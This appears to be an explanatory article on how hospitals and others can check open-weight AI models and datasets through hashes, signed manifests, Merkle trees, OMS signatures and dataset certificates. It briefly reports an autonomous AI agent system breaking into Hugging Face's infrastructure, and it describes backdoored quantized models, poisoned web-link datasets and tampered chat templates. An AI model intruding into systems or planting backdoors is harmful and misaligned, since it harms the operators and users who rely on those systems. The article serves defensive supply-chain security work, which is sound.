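# Independent verification of AI models and datasets: who can check them and what they need

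## What is checked, who checks it, and what they must already hold

Independent verification of an AI model or dataset means that someone other than its maker checks it, using files and keys that the checker already has or can get publicly. It comes up mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hospitals use these models because rules on patient data often prevent them from using outside AI services. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) describes running six open models from Hugging Face, the main public hub for such files, on an internal server at Lausanne University Hospital. University Medicine Magdeburg put a 90-billion-parameter model from Meta on its own server in March 2025, and *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026)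 reports 322 registered users there.

Suppose a hospital like these has a folder of downloaded model files and either does not want to write to the developer or has written and got no reply. It can check whether the files have changed since they were signed and, if it holds the right key, who signed them. Sometimes it can also find out how the files were produced. It cannot learn from a signature whether the model can summarise a discharge letter without inventing a diagnosis.

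The hospital could also trust the hub. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. They were probably not altered, but a user whose model came without a publisher's signature has to take the hub's word for that.

### Weights, hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

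A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they largely determine its output. Llama3.1-8B, one of the six models in Lausanne, has about eight billion weights, each a value such as 0.0132. The download also includes a configuration file, documentation and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Together, these files are one artifact, and a dataset is also an artifact.

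A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so people can check whether two files of many gigabytes are identical by comparing their 64-character hashes. However, anyone, including an attacker, can compute a hash.

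Signatures need a key pair, which is two matching numbers, one private and one public. Anyone with the public key can check a signature that only the holder of the private key could have made. A publisher might keep the private key on a locked-down signing machine and post the public key on its website.

To make a digital signature, the publisher computes the file's hash and feeds it, together with the private key, into a signing algorithm, which outputs a signature to accompany the file. The verifier recomputes the hash from the file it received and feeds that hash, the signature and the public key into a matching algorithm, which returns yes or no. If somebody changed one byte of the weights in transit to the hospital, the hospital's hash differs from the publisher's and the algorithm returns no. The US standards agency NIST prescribes this procedure for data of any kind, and *Sentry* (2025),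 a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes the same signing and verification steps for models and datasets.

NIST's *Digital Signatures* defines a successful check as confirming that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. According to *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the recipient can also show the signature to a third party, such as an auditor or a court, as evidence of who signed, and the signatory cannot easily deny having signed.

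A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a statement of who owns the key, such as "this key belongs to example-lab.org", signed by a party the verifier already trusts. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements.

### Four questions that people run together

"Is this model genuine?" can mean at least four things. Integrity means that the files are byte-for-byte identical to the ones somebody signed or recorded. Authenticity means that the signing key belongs to the publisher named on the model. Provenance concerns the inputs and process that produced the files, and behaviour concerns what the model does when it runs. Cases where a model passes one of these checks but fails another are fairly easy to find.

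An attacker who controls a download page can post an altered model along with a new manifest (a list of the files with their hashes) that matches it. Every hash will then agree, even though the publisher made neither the altered model nor the manifest.

Someone can also tamper with a file before it is signed, and the signature will still be valid. People who run models on their own machines mostly use quantized copies, in which the weights have been converted to fewer bits to fit on smaller hardware, usually by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, and then sign the result as validly as an honest one would. The signature identifies the converter but is no evidence that the file is a faithful conversion of the developer's weights.

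The developer's own signature has a similar gap. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe that the hash of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) authenticates the file but not the process that produced it. In their example, an attacker inside a legitimate training cluster backdoors a checkpoint, which still carries a valid chain of signed statements. When Google announced a stable software library for signing models, it stated that its guarantee to users holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. In an earlier post, Google (2023) conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and proposed adding signed records of how the model was built and from what.

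Behaviour is even harder to check. An engineer can read a training script and work out roughly what it will do. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that nobody can do this with trained weights by inspection alone, and Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights", so users test models instead. In Lausanne, researchers planted sentences in discharge letters, and Llama3.1 scored 99.81% at finding them, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. At picking out names, dates and other identifying details, the best of the six models scored about 0.34 out of 1, while an older and smaller kind of model with extra training for that job scored 0.94. Even perfect integrity, authenticity and provenance would not have changed these scores.

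### Three forms of claim, and whose claims to accept

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open, has tried to fit these questions into one scheme. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), with editors from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, sorts signed claims about a model into three forms. In slightly shortened wording they are:

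- Integrity claim: model X has this hash, as attested by identity A.
- Provenance claim: process P produced model X from inputs I, as attested by identity A.
- Generic property claim: model X has property P, as attested by identity A.

For a hospital, the provenance claim might be that a university lab made the model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (training it further) on a named set of French clinical notes. The property claim might be a score on a medical benchmark. The last five words, which are the same each time, express the authenticity claim, so it has no separate form here.

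What the coalition calls the claimant model depends mostly on those five words. The hospital first decides whether A is somebody whose claims it wants to accept, and only then validates the signature. If the signature is valid, the hospital treats the contents as A's claims, and if one later turns out to be false, it trusts A less from then on. The order matters because anyone can generate a key pair in a second and use it to sign a poisoned model, and the signature will be valid.

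The coalition writes that after a valid signature consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation". That seems too generous. The hospital now knows that A made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but whether the claim is true still depends on A's honesty and competence. The same paper says that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to test as well. Consumers can lower their trust in A after a false claim only if somebody notices that the claim was false.

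Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a document from the makers of software for public logs, gives the person who checks a claim a separate role. The claimant signs a statement, and a "believer" relies on it before taking some action. A "claim verifier" is anyone who can test whether the claim is true, and an arbiter deals with claimants who have made false claims. A hospital that checks a signature would ordinarily be called a verifier, but in Trillian's terms it is a believer. The distinction is useful because different parts of a claim need different people to test them. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* gives the example of a phone update. The phone maker's security team can compare the hash with its release log, but a security company needs to analyse the update to test the claim that it works and has no known attack vectors.

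Anyone who has a model's files can test an integrity claim about it. A property claim needs someone with the benchmark and enough hardware to run it, and a provenance claim about a conversion needs someone who can repeat the conversion. A claim about training from scratch may be impossible for anyone to test by repetition, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus note.

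How much of this checking a hospital should wait for depends on the stakes. Trillian distinguishes two strategies. Under "trust but verify", the believer acts at once and relies on others to catch false claims later. Those others must be able to find the claims, which is why the logs are public. Under "verify before use", the believer waits for a test. A hospital that wants help with staff circulars could reasonably accept a publisher's benchmark score. For advice on treatment, it would want its own test results first, and in Lausanne those results were poor enough to rule out that use.

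### Who the verifiers are

The signature calculation needs no special equipment, so almost anyone can run it. The parties who might do so differ in what else they have to hand. Roughly, and with many exceptions:

| Verifier | Files | Signature | Trusted key | Source inputs | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | If released | Seldom | No | Enough for hashes and a small model |
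| Deployer | Yes | If released | For approved publishers | Seldom | Enough for its own tests |
| Hub | Yes | If uploaded | For some publishers | Only public ones | Large |
| Auditor | From the client or the hub | If released | Usually has to obtain it | In part | Varies |
| Regulator | If public | If released | Usually has to obtain it | Seldom | Usually modest |
| Independent rebuilder | Yes | If released | For the source weights | Yes, or the rebuild fails | Enough for a conversion, rarely for training |

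The hospital's IT department is a deployer, and the doctors are users who will rarely look at a signature. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that hosts the model signing project, notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the deployer needs its own check. The coalition wants that check right after download and, ideally, again just before the model loads into memory. It also wants the deployer to apply its own rules. For example, a hospital could refuse any model in the pickle format, because opening such a file can run code.

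Hubs can check signatures on upload and reject files that fail. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools, leaves users to decide whether to repeat the check or rely on the hub's. Relying on the hub is convenient, but it means the hospital is again trusting the hub, and the coalition is right that the consumer should verify anyway.

Auditors and regulators get involved later, often after something has gone wrong. If a model turns out to be biased, an auditor can trace the signed provenance claims back towards the data, as far back as those claims go. A regulator can use a signature as evidence of who released what. Google TrustFabric lists regulators among the possible arbiters, along with the technology press and security companies.

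The independent rebuilder needs the most. To repeat a quantization, Liu and Tsai require the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data used in the conversion and the original software environment. Anyone who can collect these may do the rebuild. Sigsum, a project for public logs of signed statements, describes the verifier of a rebuildable program as "any interested party" and adds that no official body acts as arbiter.

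### What "without vendor access" requires beforehand

Checking a model without vendor access means that the verifier uses none of the maker's staff, servers, logs or unpublished data during the check. The maker must still have released the files and a signature over them beforehand. If it never signed them, a verifier such as a hospital cannot make up for that later. It can compute the files' hashes, but can compare them only with the hashes the hub displays.

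The hospital must also already have the publisher's public key, or be able to get it by a route that an attacker does not control. People tend to skip this condition. Even if the publisher signs its models, the attacker who controls the download page can alter the weights, sign them with his own private key and post his own public key under the publisher's name. If the hospital takes the files, signature and key from that page, it will run the check correctly and the check will pass. The check would fail if the hospital had copied the key from the publisher's own website last year, or relied on a certificate from an authority it already trusted.

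*Modelstamp* (2026), which presents a tool for checking machine-learning files before a program loads them, tests several such substitutions. An attacker can replace a signed file with an unsigned one, so the verifier must require a signature. The attacker can also sign with a different key, so the verifier must require a particular key. Finally, the attacker can serve an old release, perhaps one with a known flaw, along with its original signature. That signature is still valid, so the verifier needs another source to tell which version is current.

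The tool uses one secret key that the signer and verifier share, so anyone who can check a file can also forge a signed one. *Modelstamp* includes replacement by a holder of the shared key among its scenarios. Public keys remove this problem because the hospital's copy can't be used for signing. However, someone who steals the publisher's private key can still sign any file, and the hospital will accept those files until it learns of the theft.

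The coalition writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model on its way to the user. This is more or less true for a hospital that demands a signature, holds the right key and knows which release it wants, but a hospital that accepts whatever key the hub's page offers is not protected.

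## Checking that model and dataset files are unchanged

A model usually arrives as a folder of files, so the hospital has several hashes to compare with the publisher's manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signed list instead of a separate signature for each file, since consumers would otherwise have to fetch and check many signatures. With separate signatures, an attacker could also combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every file would still pass its signature check.

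### A check with three files

Anyone can repeat the check on a toy model with three tiny files. The file config.json contains the two characters {}, tokenizer.txt contains abc, and weights.bin contains the digit 1. None of the files ends with a line break. The publisher's program runs SHA-256 on each file and gets hashes that begin 44136fa3, ba7816bf and 6b86b273. It writes each hash beside the file's name in the manifest.

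The program then puts the manifest into a canonical form, with fixed rules for the order of the entries, the spacing and the character encoding. Otherwise, one computer might list config.json first and another weights.bin, and the two manifests would have different hashes although the files are the same. The fixed form also lets the publisher hash the manifest itself to get a root hash, a single value that stands for the whole model and that an auditor can quote in a report. The publisher signs the manifest and releases it with the files.

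The hospital validates the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest and runs SHA-256 on the files on its own disk. Suppose somebody has changed the 1 in weights.bin to a 2:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the hospital's machine | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 44136fa3… | 44136fa3… | Yes |
| tokenizer.txt | ba7816bf… | ba7816bf… | Yes |
| weights.bin | 6b86b273… | d4735e3a… | No |

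Under the coalition's rule, a model passes only if every file matches, so this model fails. The hospital now knows which file differs, but not how much of it. Any change to a file produces an unrelated hash, so the hospital cannot tell from the hash whether a faulty disk flipped one bit or an attacker replaced all the weights.

The publisher and the hospital also need to use the same settings. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the hashing part of the model signing library, lists three hash methods, with SHA-256 as the default. If the two used different methods, every file would fail the check, even if it hadn't changed.

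### Second preimages and collisions

The hospital relies on a property called second-preimage resistance, which means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, so an attacker who tries altered models at random needs about 2^256 attempts to find a match. A trillion machines that each tested a trillion files a second since the Big Bang would have made about 2^138 attempts by now.

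A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Finding one is much easier than matching the hash of a given file, because the attacker can choose both files. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried, so about 2^128 attempts are enough to find a collision for SHA-256, which is still far out of reach. For the older SHA-1, researchers published a pair of colliding PDF files in 2017.

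A dishonest publisher could exploit hash collisions by preparing a harmless model and a backdoored model with the same hash, then giving the harmless one to an auditor and the backdoored one to a hospital. The auditor's report, the manifest and the signature would all match the hospital's copy. Someone who contributes a file to a dataset has the same opportunity, because they choose the file before the publisher hashes it. Collisions are of little use to an outsider who tampers with a download, because the outsider has to match the hash of a file the publisher has already fixed.

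With SHA-256, a cheating publisher would find it easier to sign two different manifests, one for each audience, than to find a collision (two different files with the same hash). The hospital can detect the two manifests in seconds by comparing its root hash with the one in the audit report. That comparison would not detect a collision, so a verifier should refuse any manifest that uses SHA-1. Such manifests still turn up. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, the coalition behind a standard for signed records on photographs and video, includes an example that lists SHA-1 as the method for a model's parameter file. This is probably a mistake, since the same hash is labelled SHA-256 for the next file, but people may still copy the example.

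### Hashing in pieces

SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the step before. If a model's eight billion weights, at two bytes each, are stored in one 16 GB file, a single processor core has to hash all of it. The publisher can instead split the file into pieces and hash them in parallel. Sigstore's library has an option for 1 GB pieces, which would give 16 hashes for this file. This makes the manifest longer, and the library uses one hash per file by default.

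A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described in 1979, condenses the hashes of the pieces into one value. Here is a tree for a file in four pieces, where H means "hash of" and the plus sign means that the program joins two hashes end to end:

```
                  root = H(H12 + H34)
                 /                   \
      H12 = H(H1 + H2)         H34 = H(H3 + H4)
         /        \               /        \
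       H1          H2           H3          H4
       |           |            |           |
    piece 1     piece 2      piece 3     piece 4
```

Changing a byte in piece 3 changes H3, H34 and the root, but not H1, H2, H4 or H12. A publisher who corrects piece 3 therefore has to recompute three values instead of seven.

The hospital can also use the tree to check one piece without the others. Suppose it has only piece 3 and a root it trusts. It hashes the piece to get H3, joins H3 and H4 to get H34, and joins H12 and H34 to get the root. It needs only H4 and H12 from somebody else. For a file in a million pieces, it would need about 20 such values. Public logs of signed statements use the same structure to show that they contain a particular entry.

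A file's Merkle root differs from its plain SHA-256 hash and depends on the size of the pieces the file is split into, so the signer and verifier have to agree on the hashing method and the piece size. *Sentry* uses 8,192-byte pieces, or about a million pieces for its largest test model.

*Sentry* can also record a hash for each layer of a model. This is useful for fine-tuning, which often changes only some layers. A hospital that adapted the last few layers to its own discharge letters could show an auditor that all the other layers still match the developer's. For ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers, this increases the signed record from 558 bytes to 294 KB, which is still tiny compared with the model.

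### What hashing costs

Hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size on disk, and the Sigstore project expects hashing to be the slowest part of both signing and verification. Two papers from October 2025 propose speeding it up by hashing on the GPU, the graphics processor on which large models usually run. *Sentry* reports timings for models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, about a fifth of the size of the Llama model in Lausanne. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) discusses models of more than 100 GB, but its figures are best treated as estimates.

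| Source | Hardware | Amount of data | Time or speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentry* | 64-core AMD processor | 8.6 GB (GPT2-XL) | Up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash method | Timed |
| *Sentry* | NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU | 8.6 GB | Up to 269 times faster with SHA-3 | Timed |
| *Sentry* | NVIDIA A100 GPU | 8.6 GB | 52 times faster with SHA-256 | Timed |
| Spoczynski and Melara | Ordinary processor | 100 GB | "Several minutes" | Estimate |
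| Spoczynski and Melara | Ordinary processor | 10,000 models of 50 GB | 50 to 100 hours | Estimate |
| Spoczynski and Melara | GPU | 100 GB | Seconds | Claim |

The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, which the AMD processor had to compute without built-in instructions. Modern processors have such instructions for SHA-256, and with that method the A6000 was between 1.1 and 30 times faster, depending on the model and on how the program read the GPU's memory. The comparison also favors the GPU because the baseline hashed each model in a single sequence. A 64-core processor that hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel would probably have done better.

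The check's memory use also matters because GPU memory is scarce. For GPT2-XL, a simple version of the program needed an extra 8.6 GB because it first copied all the layers into one continuous block. The best version read the layers in place and needed 54 MB.

Spoczynski and Melara's estimates of checking time don't agree with one another. They estimate several minutes for a 100 GB model, but also 50 to 100 hours for ten thousand models of 50 GB. The second estimate implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, at which a 100 GB model would take about a minute. At *Sentry*'s slowest measured rate, about 0.33 GB a second, it would take five minutes. Spoczynski and Melara also claim that a GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but the files first have to reach the GPU. At the 32 GB a second they give for the connection from main memory, the transfer alone would take about three seconds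 for 100 GB.

A hospital that restarts its model once a week can easily spare one to five minutes for the check. A cloud company that starts copies of large models all day has more reason to use the GPU methods. For most others, the time it takes is a weak reason to skip the check.

### Changes that the manifest does not cover

All of this protects only the files in the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that OpenSSF's signature format can treat weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit, with a hash for each file. However, the library lets the signer and the verifier leave files out. By default, it skips the housekeeping files of git, a common tool for tracking versions, and an example in Sigstore's documentation also leaves out README.md.

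The documentation describes the files left out of the check as ones that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute. The rule is sensible, but an excluded README often contains installation instructions. An attacker could edit these to tell the hospital's staff to install his own software package, and every hash would still match. The hospital should at least read the list of exceptions before copying a verification command from a web page.

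A program that checks only the files listed in the manifest won't notice a file that somebody has added to the folder. The added file is harmless unless something opens it, but some loading programs look for optional files by name and use whatever they find. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, tells users to make sure before the check that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their local copy. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing components that the manifest doesn't list. A verifier can also find extra files by comparing the names in the folder with those in the manifest.

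A chat template is a short piece of text and code that wraps each user message in the markers and standing instructions the model needs. It takes up only a small file, or part of one, but can greatly change the model's answers. Suppose somebody adds a standing instruction to recommend one particular painkiller. The weights would still match the developer's, so a hospital that hashed only the weights, because they make up nearly all of the download, would miss the change. A manifest of the whole folder would reveal it. The manifest would not help if the hospital's own software supplied a different template when it started the model, because that template was never part of the download.

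The code that loads a model raises a similar problem. Some models need their own Python code, which the publisher may put in the folder. The configuration file can instead give an address from which the loader fetches the code. The manifest then covers only the address, so whoever controls that address can change the code afterwards.

Many people also run a model with an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the model for a particular job. C2PA discusses LoRA, the most popular kind, which users can download separately and add or remove. The base model's files match their manifest whether or not an adapter is running, so the adapter needs its own entry. C2PA suggests that an adapter's record name both the base model and the data used for fine-tuning.

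A model also depends on the machine-learning library, the drivers and the operating system. Spoczynski and Melara complain that current verification covers only the model and not this environment. In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane had already proposed manifests for source code, packages and containers (bundles of software that run as a unit), as well as for models and datasets, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. A hospital could use a manifest for the container that runs its model, but it would then have a new one to check after every security update.

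### Files that change after the check

A hash describes a file as it was when the program read it. If the IT department checks the model on Friday and the server loads it after a restart on Monday, anyone with write access to the disk could replace the weights over the weekend. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Sentry* argues that users should ideally check a model every time they use it because of insider attacks, such as that of an intern whom ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed for sabotaging an AI project.

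Checking a file right before loading it, as the coalition recommends, shortens the gap between the two steps from days to seconds. To guard against changes to the file on disk during those seconds, the program has to read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and load the model from the same bytes. Spoczynski and Melara's sample code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, instead reads and hashes the file, then opens it a second time to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads and get past the check. Large organisations may also store the result of an earlier check to save time, but Spoczynski and Melara warn that this result is no longer valid if somebody changes the weights later.

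Even when the program reads the file only once, an ordinary processor hashes the weights before they go to the GPU, so someone with access to the connection or to the GPU's memory could still alter them after the check. Both papers therefore propose hashing the weights after they reach the GPU. *Sentry* does this today but assumes that the user's machine is secure. Spoczynski and Melara want to remove that assumption by using Intel hardware that would isolate the processor and GPU together, but they list this protection as a future capability.

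The hospital should address the gap on the disk first, because an attacker who can rewrite GPU memory on its server can probably also replace the checking program or change the text that the doctors see.

### Harmless changes that fail the check

A hash mismatch can occur without an attack. For example, someone may have converted a model from pickle to Safetensors, a format that cannot run code when loaded. The weights stay the same, but the bytes around them change, so the file's hash changes too. Hashes also change when a hub splits a large file into smaller ones or a program changes the line endings in a text file.

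IBM's instructions cover another ordinary cause of a failed check. Git often handles very large files through an extension called git-lfs. If a user downloads the folder without it, the folder contains small text files that point to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The check correctly fails, and the user then needs to complete the download.

*Sentry* avoids some of these false alarms because it hashes the weights in memory, after the program loads them from their file. Two file formats that hold the same numbers in the same order and precision should then give the same hash. Each model's hash was also identical on four different NVIDIA GPUs. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the configuration, tokenizer or template, so the hospital would still need a manifest for those. Quantization changes the weights, so a quantized model won't match the original whichever hash is used.

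When a check fails, the hospital should keep the model out of use, find which file differs and download it again. If the new copy also differs, the hospital needs the publisher's hash for that exact format. Without that hash, it cannot tell from hashes alone whether a conversion was careless or malicious.

### Datasets in one file or many

A dataset in a single file is the simplest case, because one hash covers all of it. C2PA notes that many existing training sets have this form. A manifest usually can't be put inside a text dataset, because the extra lines could break the programs that read it. C2PA and Stokes and colleagues both put the manifest in a separate file next to the data, which they call a sidecar.

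A compressed archive has a different hash from the file inside it. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits, for example, comes as a gzip archive. C2PA suggests that the manifest for the unpacked file should also name the archive it came from, so that users can link the two. A publisher who compresses the same data again may get a different archive, because gzip can store a timestamp in its output.

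Larger datasets consist of many files, often called shards. Stokes and colleagues proposed cutting large files into fixed-length chunks and hashing each one, so that a team can check the chunks in parallel before training. In C2PA, a top-level manifest lists the parts of the dataset, such as the training, test and evaluation sets, and each part has its own list of files and hashes.

This division is useful because an attacker can harm a model without changing any image or sentence in the data. C2PA lists tampering with the annotations, the split into parts and the order in which the model sees the data. For example, someone might move the test questions into the training set, and the model's score would rise because it had already seen the answers. A plain collection of file hashes would be the same before and after the move, but a manifest for each part would show files missing from the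 test set and added to the training set.

Training programs usually shuffle the data and may mix several datasets in one batch. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the bytes, so it cannot follow data that arrive in random order. *Sentry* solves this with a method called lattice hashing, in which the program hashes each item and adds up the results:

total = (h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ)) mod q

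Here h(M₁) is the hash of the first item, k is the number of items, and "mod q" means that the sum starts again from zero when it reaches q. Suppose three images have the toy hashes 3, 5 and 9, and q is 16. Their sum is 17, which wraps round to 1, and the order of the images doesn't affect it. If the publisher withdraws the third image, it subtracts 9 from the total of 1, which wraps round to 8, the total for the remaining two. The program keeps a separate running total for each dataset in the mixture. *Sentry* uses this method with 64-byte totals, each divided into 32 slots that wrap round independently.

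In tests with small batches of 32 items, this check took 13% of the data-loading time on the GPU for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, compared with 41% for a version on an ordinary processor. For the text dataset HellaSwag, the shares were 5% on the GPU and 76% on the ordinary processor.

The first drawback is that the program knows the total only after it has gone through all the data. By the time it reports a mismatch, the model has already trained on the altered items, and the team has to throw that run away. The second is that relabelled images could go unnoticed if, as *Sentry* describes, the hash is computed over an image's pixels and the label is stored alongside. Stokes and colleagues hash the labels together with the data, which is safer.

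### Datasets made of web links

Some of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, without the images. Anyone who wants the data downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million pairs of addresses and captions. A hash of the list shows that the addresses are unchanged, but not whether the images at those addresses have changed.

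In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how an attacker could poison a dataset that is distributed as a list of picture addresses. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and then serve different files from the listed addresses to people who later download the dataset. They calculated that for $60 an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of a similar list called COYO-700M. The list would not have changed, so its hash would have stayed the same.

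The obvious defence is to publish a hash of each picture along with its address, so that the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. C2PA provides a standard structure for this, which lists each address with the hash of its file. Its guidance includes an example dated November 2023. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 400 million of them take about 13 GB, much less than the pictures.

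The hashes must date from when someone selected or inspected the pictures. If an attacker controlled a domain by then, the publisher will have hashed the attacker's pictures, and they will pass the check.

In practice, harmless changes cause more trouble than malicious ones. Websites often resize and recompress their pictures, which changes the hashes. Discarding every mismatch therefore loses many harmless pictures, but keeping mismatches gives up the protection that the hashes provide. Other pictures disappear from the web. Two teams that download the same list a year apart and discard every mismatch will end up with different datasets, even though every picture they kept passes the check. A team that wants others to be able to check its training data therefore needs a second manifest for the pictures it used.

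The publisher could avoid all this by distributing the dataset's pictures itself as an ordinary collection of shards, if it has the storage and the right to do so.

### What a dataset certificate covers

A hospital that relies on someone else's check of a dataset needs to know what that party did. FAIR², a specification for packaging and describing datasets, has draft rules that set this out unusually clearly. The rules define two statuses, but under the draft, producers and consumers should not rely on either until FAIR²'s governing body has settled some open questions.

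"FAIR²-Validated" means that a dataset passed automated checks that the required fields are present, the licence address works, and the description gives a SHA-256 hash for every file. The rules don't require anyone to download the files and compare them with these hashes, so a dataset could be Validated even if every hash were wrong.

"FAIR²-Certified" means that an authorised certifier has signed a statement about the dataset. The statement must include a scope, which is a list of the things that the certifier looked at:

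| Term in the scope | What the certifier did |
|---|---|
| metadata-conformance | Checked the description against the specification |
| data-integrity | Downloaded the files and compared their SHA-256 hashes |
| license-verification | Checked that the licence exists and fits the stated access rights |
| process-attestation | Reviewed the records of how people and software made the dataset |
| temporal-proof | Attached a timestamp from an outside service or a blockchain |

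For open datasets, the draft recommends everything in this table except the timestamp. For restricted datasets, a certifier who has not seen the files may still issue a certificate, but must limit its scope to metadata-conformance and license-verification. For example, if Lausanne published a description of its discharge letters, patient confidentiality would probably keep an outside certifier from seeing the letters.

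This is defensible, since a checked description and licence have some value and users can read the limit in the scope. But FAIR² hasn't decided whether to give these datasets the same "Certified" mark as the others or a separate one such as "Certified-Metadata". A separate mark seems clearly better, because many users will see the mark on a web page and never open the scope.

The draft also leaves open whether producers may declare their own datasets Validated, and whether certificates should expire after a year or last until somebody revokes them. It does prohibit organisations from certifying datasets they funded, which would be a conflict of interest.

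A hospital that finds "data-integrity" in the scope knows that the declared hashes matched the files the certifier downloaded. The hospital still has to hash its own copy and compare the result with the declared hashes, because the certifier checked a different download, perhaps months earlier.

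## Checking who signed a model

An attacker who can replace a model can usually replace its manifest too, so the hospital also has to check who signed the manifest. The main open format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac and colleagues introduced in June 2025. An OMS signature is one file, called model.sig by default, that the publisher puts next to the model. The publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model.

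A Python package makes and checks these files. Its latest release as of May 2026 was version 1.1.1, from October 2025 (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) called version 1.0 the first stable release in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, but the listing for 1.1.1 still labels the package "Alpha". A hospital that builds the check into its routine should probably stay on one version and test each new one before switching.

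### Inside a signature file

For the toy model with three files, model.sig would look roughly like this:

```
Sigstore bundle (model.sig)
|
+-- verification material (a key, or certificates,
|   or a certificate and a log entry)
|
+-- signed envelope
    |
    +-- signature
    |
    +-- in-toto statement
        +-- type: model signature, version 1.0
        +-- config.json      44136fa3...
        +-- tokenizer.txt    ba7816bf...
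        +-- weights.bin      6b86b273...
        +-- room for further claims
```

The innermost layer holds the manifest in the format of in-toto, a project that defines a standard form for signed statements about software, so that other tools can read it. An envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) surrounds this statement and keeps it together with its signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that without the envelope the publisher would have to distribute two files. The signature covers both the statement and a label for its type, so nobody can pass off a signature on another kind of document as a signature on a model.

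The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material needed to check the signature. The bundle format is the same even for publishers who never use Sigstore's services, so one program can read all OMS signatures.

An auditor can read the manifest without the signing tool, because the envelope stores the statement in base64, a way of writing data as plain text. Red Hat decodes it with one line of ordinary commands.

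The OMS signature format has room for further claims, but their use is mostly still planned. Sigstore wants to use that room for the contents of model cards, the documents in which publishers describe their models. For now, an OMS signature ties a signer to a list of files. If the publisher's README names the training data, the signature covers that statement only as part of the file.

The verification material comes with the model, so the hospital needs something from another source to compare it with. OMS allows four kinds.

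### Four ways to anchor the key

| Method | What the hospital must hold beforehand | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | With the private key, sign any model as the publisher until the hospital stops accepting the key |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate | The same |
| Organisation's own certificate authority | The authority's root certificate | With one signer's key, sign as that signer; with the authority's key, create new signers |
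| Sigstore certificate tied to a login | Sigstore's trust root, the expected account and the login service | With the account, sign as the publisher until the publisher recovers it, leaving a public record each time |

A bare key is the simplest option. The hospital stores the publisher's public key once and checks every release against it. The key has no expiry date, so if someone steals the private key, the publisher has to reach everyone who holds the public key and tell them to delete it. Publishers can make theft harder by keeping the private key in a hardware device, which the signing tool supports. An intruder on the signing machine might still get the device to sign something, but generally couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

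A self-signed certificate adds a name and an expiry date to the public key. The publisher writes both, so the hospital has no more reason to believe the name than to trust the key alone. The expiry date also gives limited protection against a stolen key. Hospitals keep models for years and would want to accept signatures made before the certificate expired, but a thief can backdate a new signature by changing the clock on his computer. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, a guide to another tool that uses Sigstore bundles, warns that without a public log there is no trusted proof of when a signature was made. Red Hat adds that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

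A large lab can run its own certificate authority. The hospital stores the authority's root certificate, and the lab can give each team its own signing key and replace those keys without contacting the hospital. A thief who steals one team's key can sign with it until the key's certificate expires or the hospital learns that the lab has withdrawn it. Stealing the authority's own key is much worse, because the thief can issue certificates in any name.

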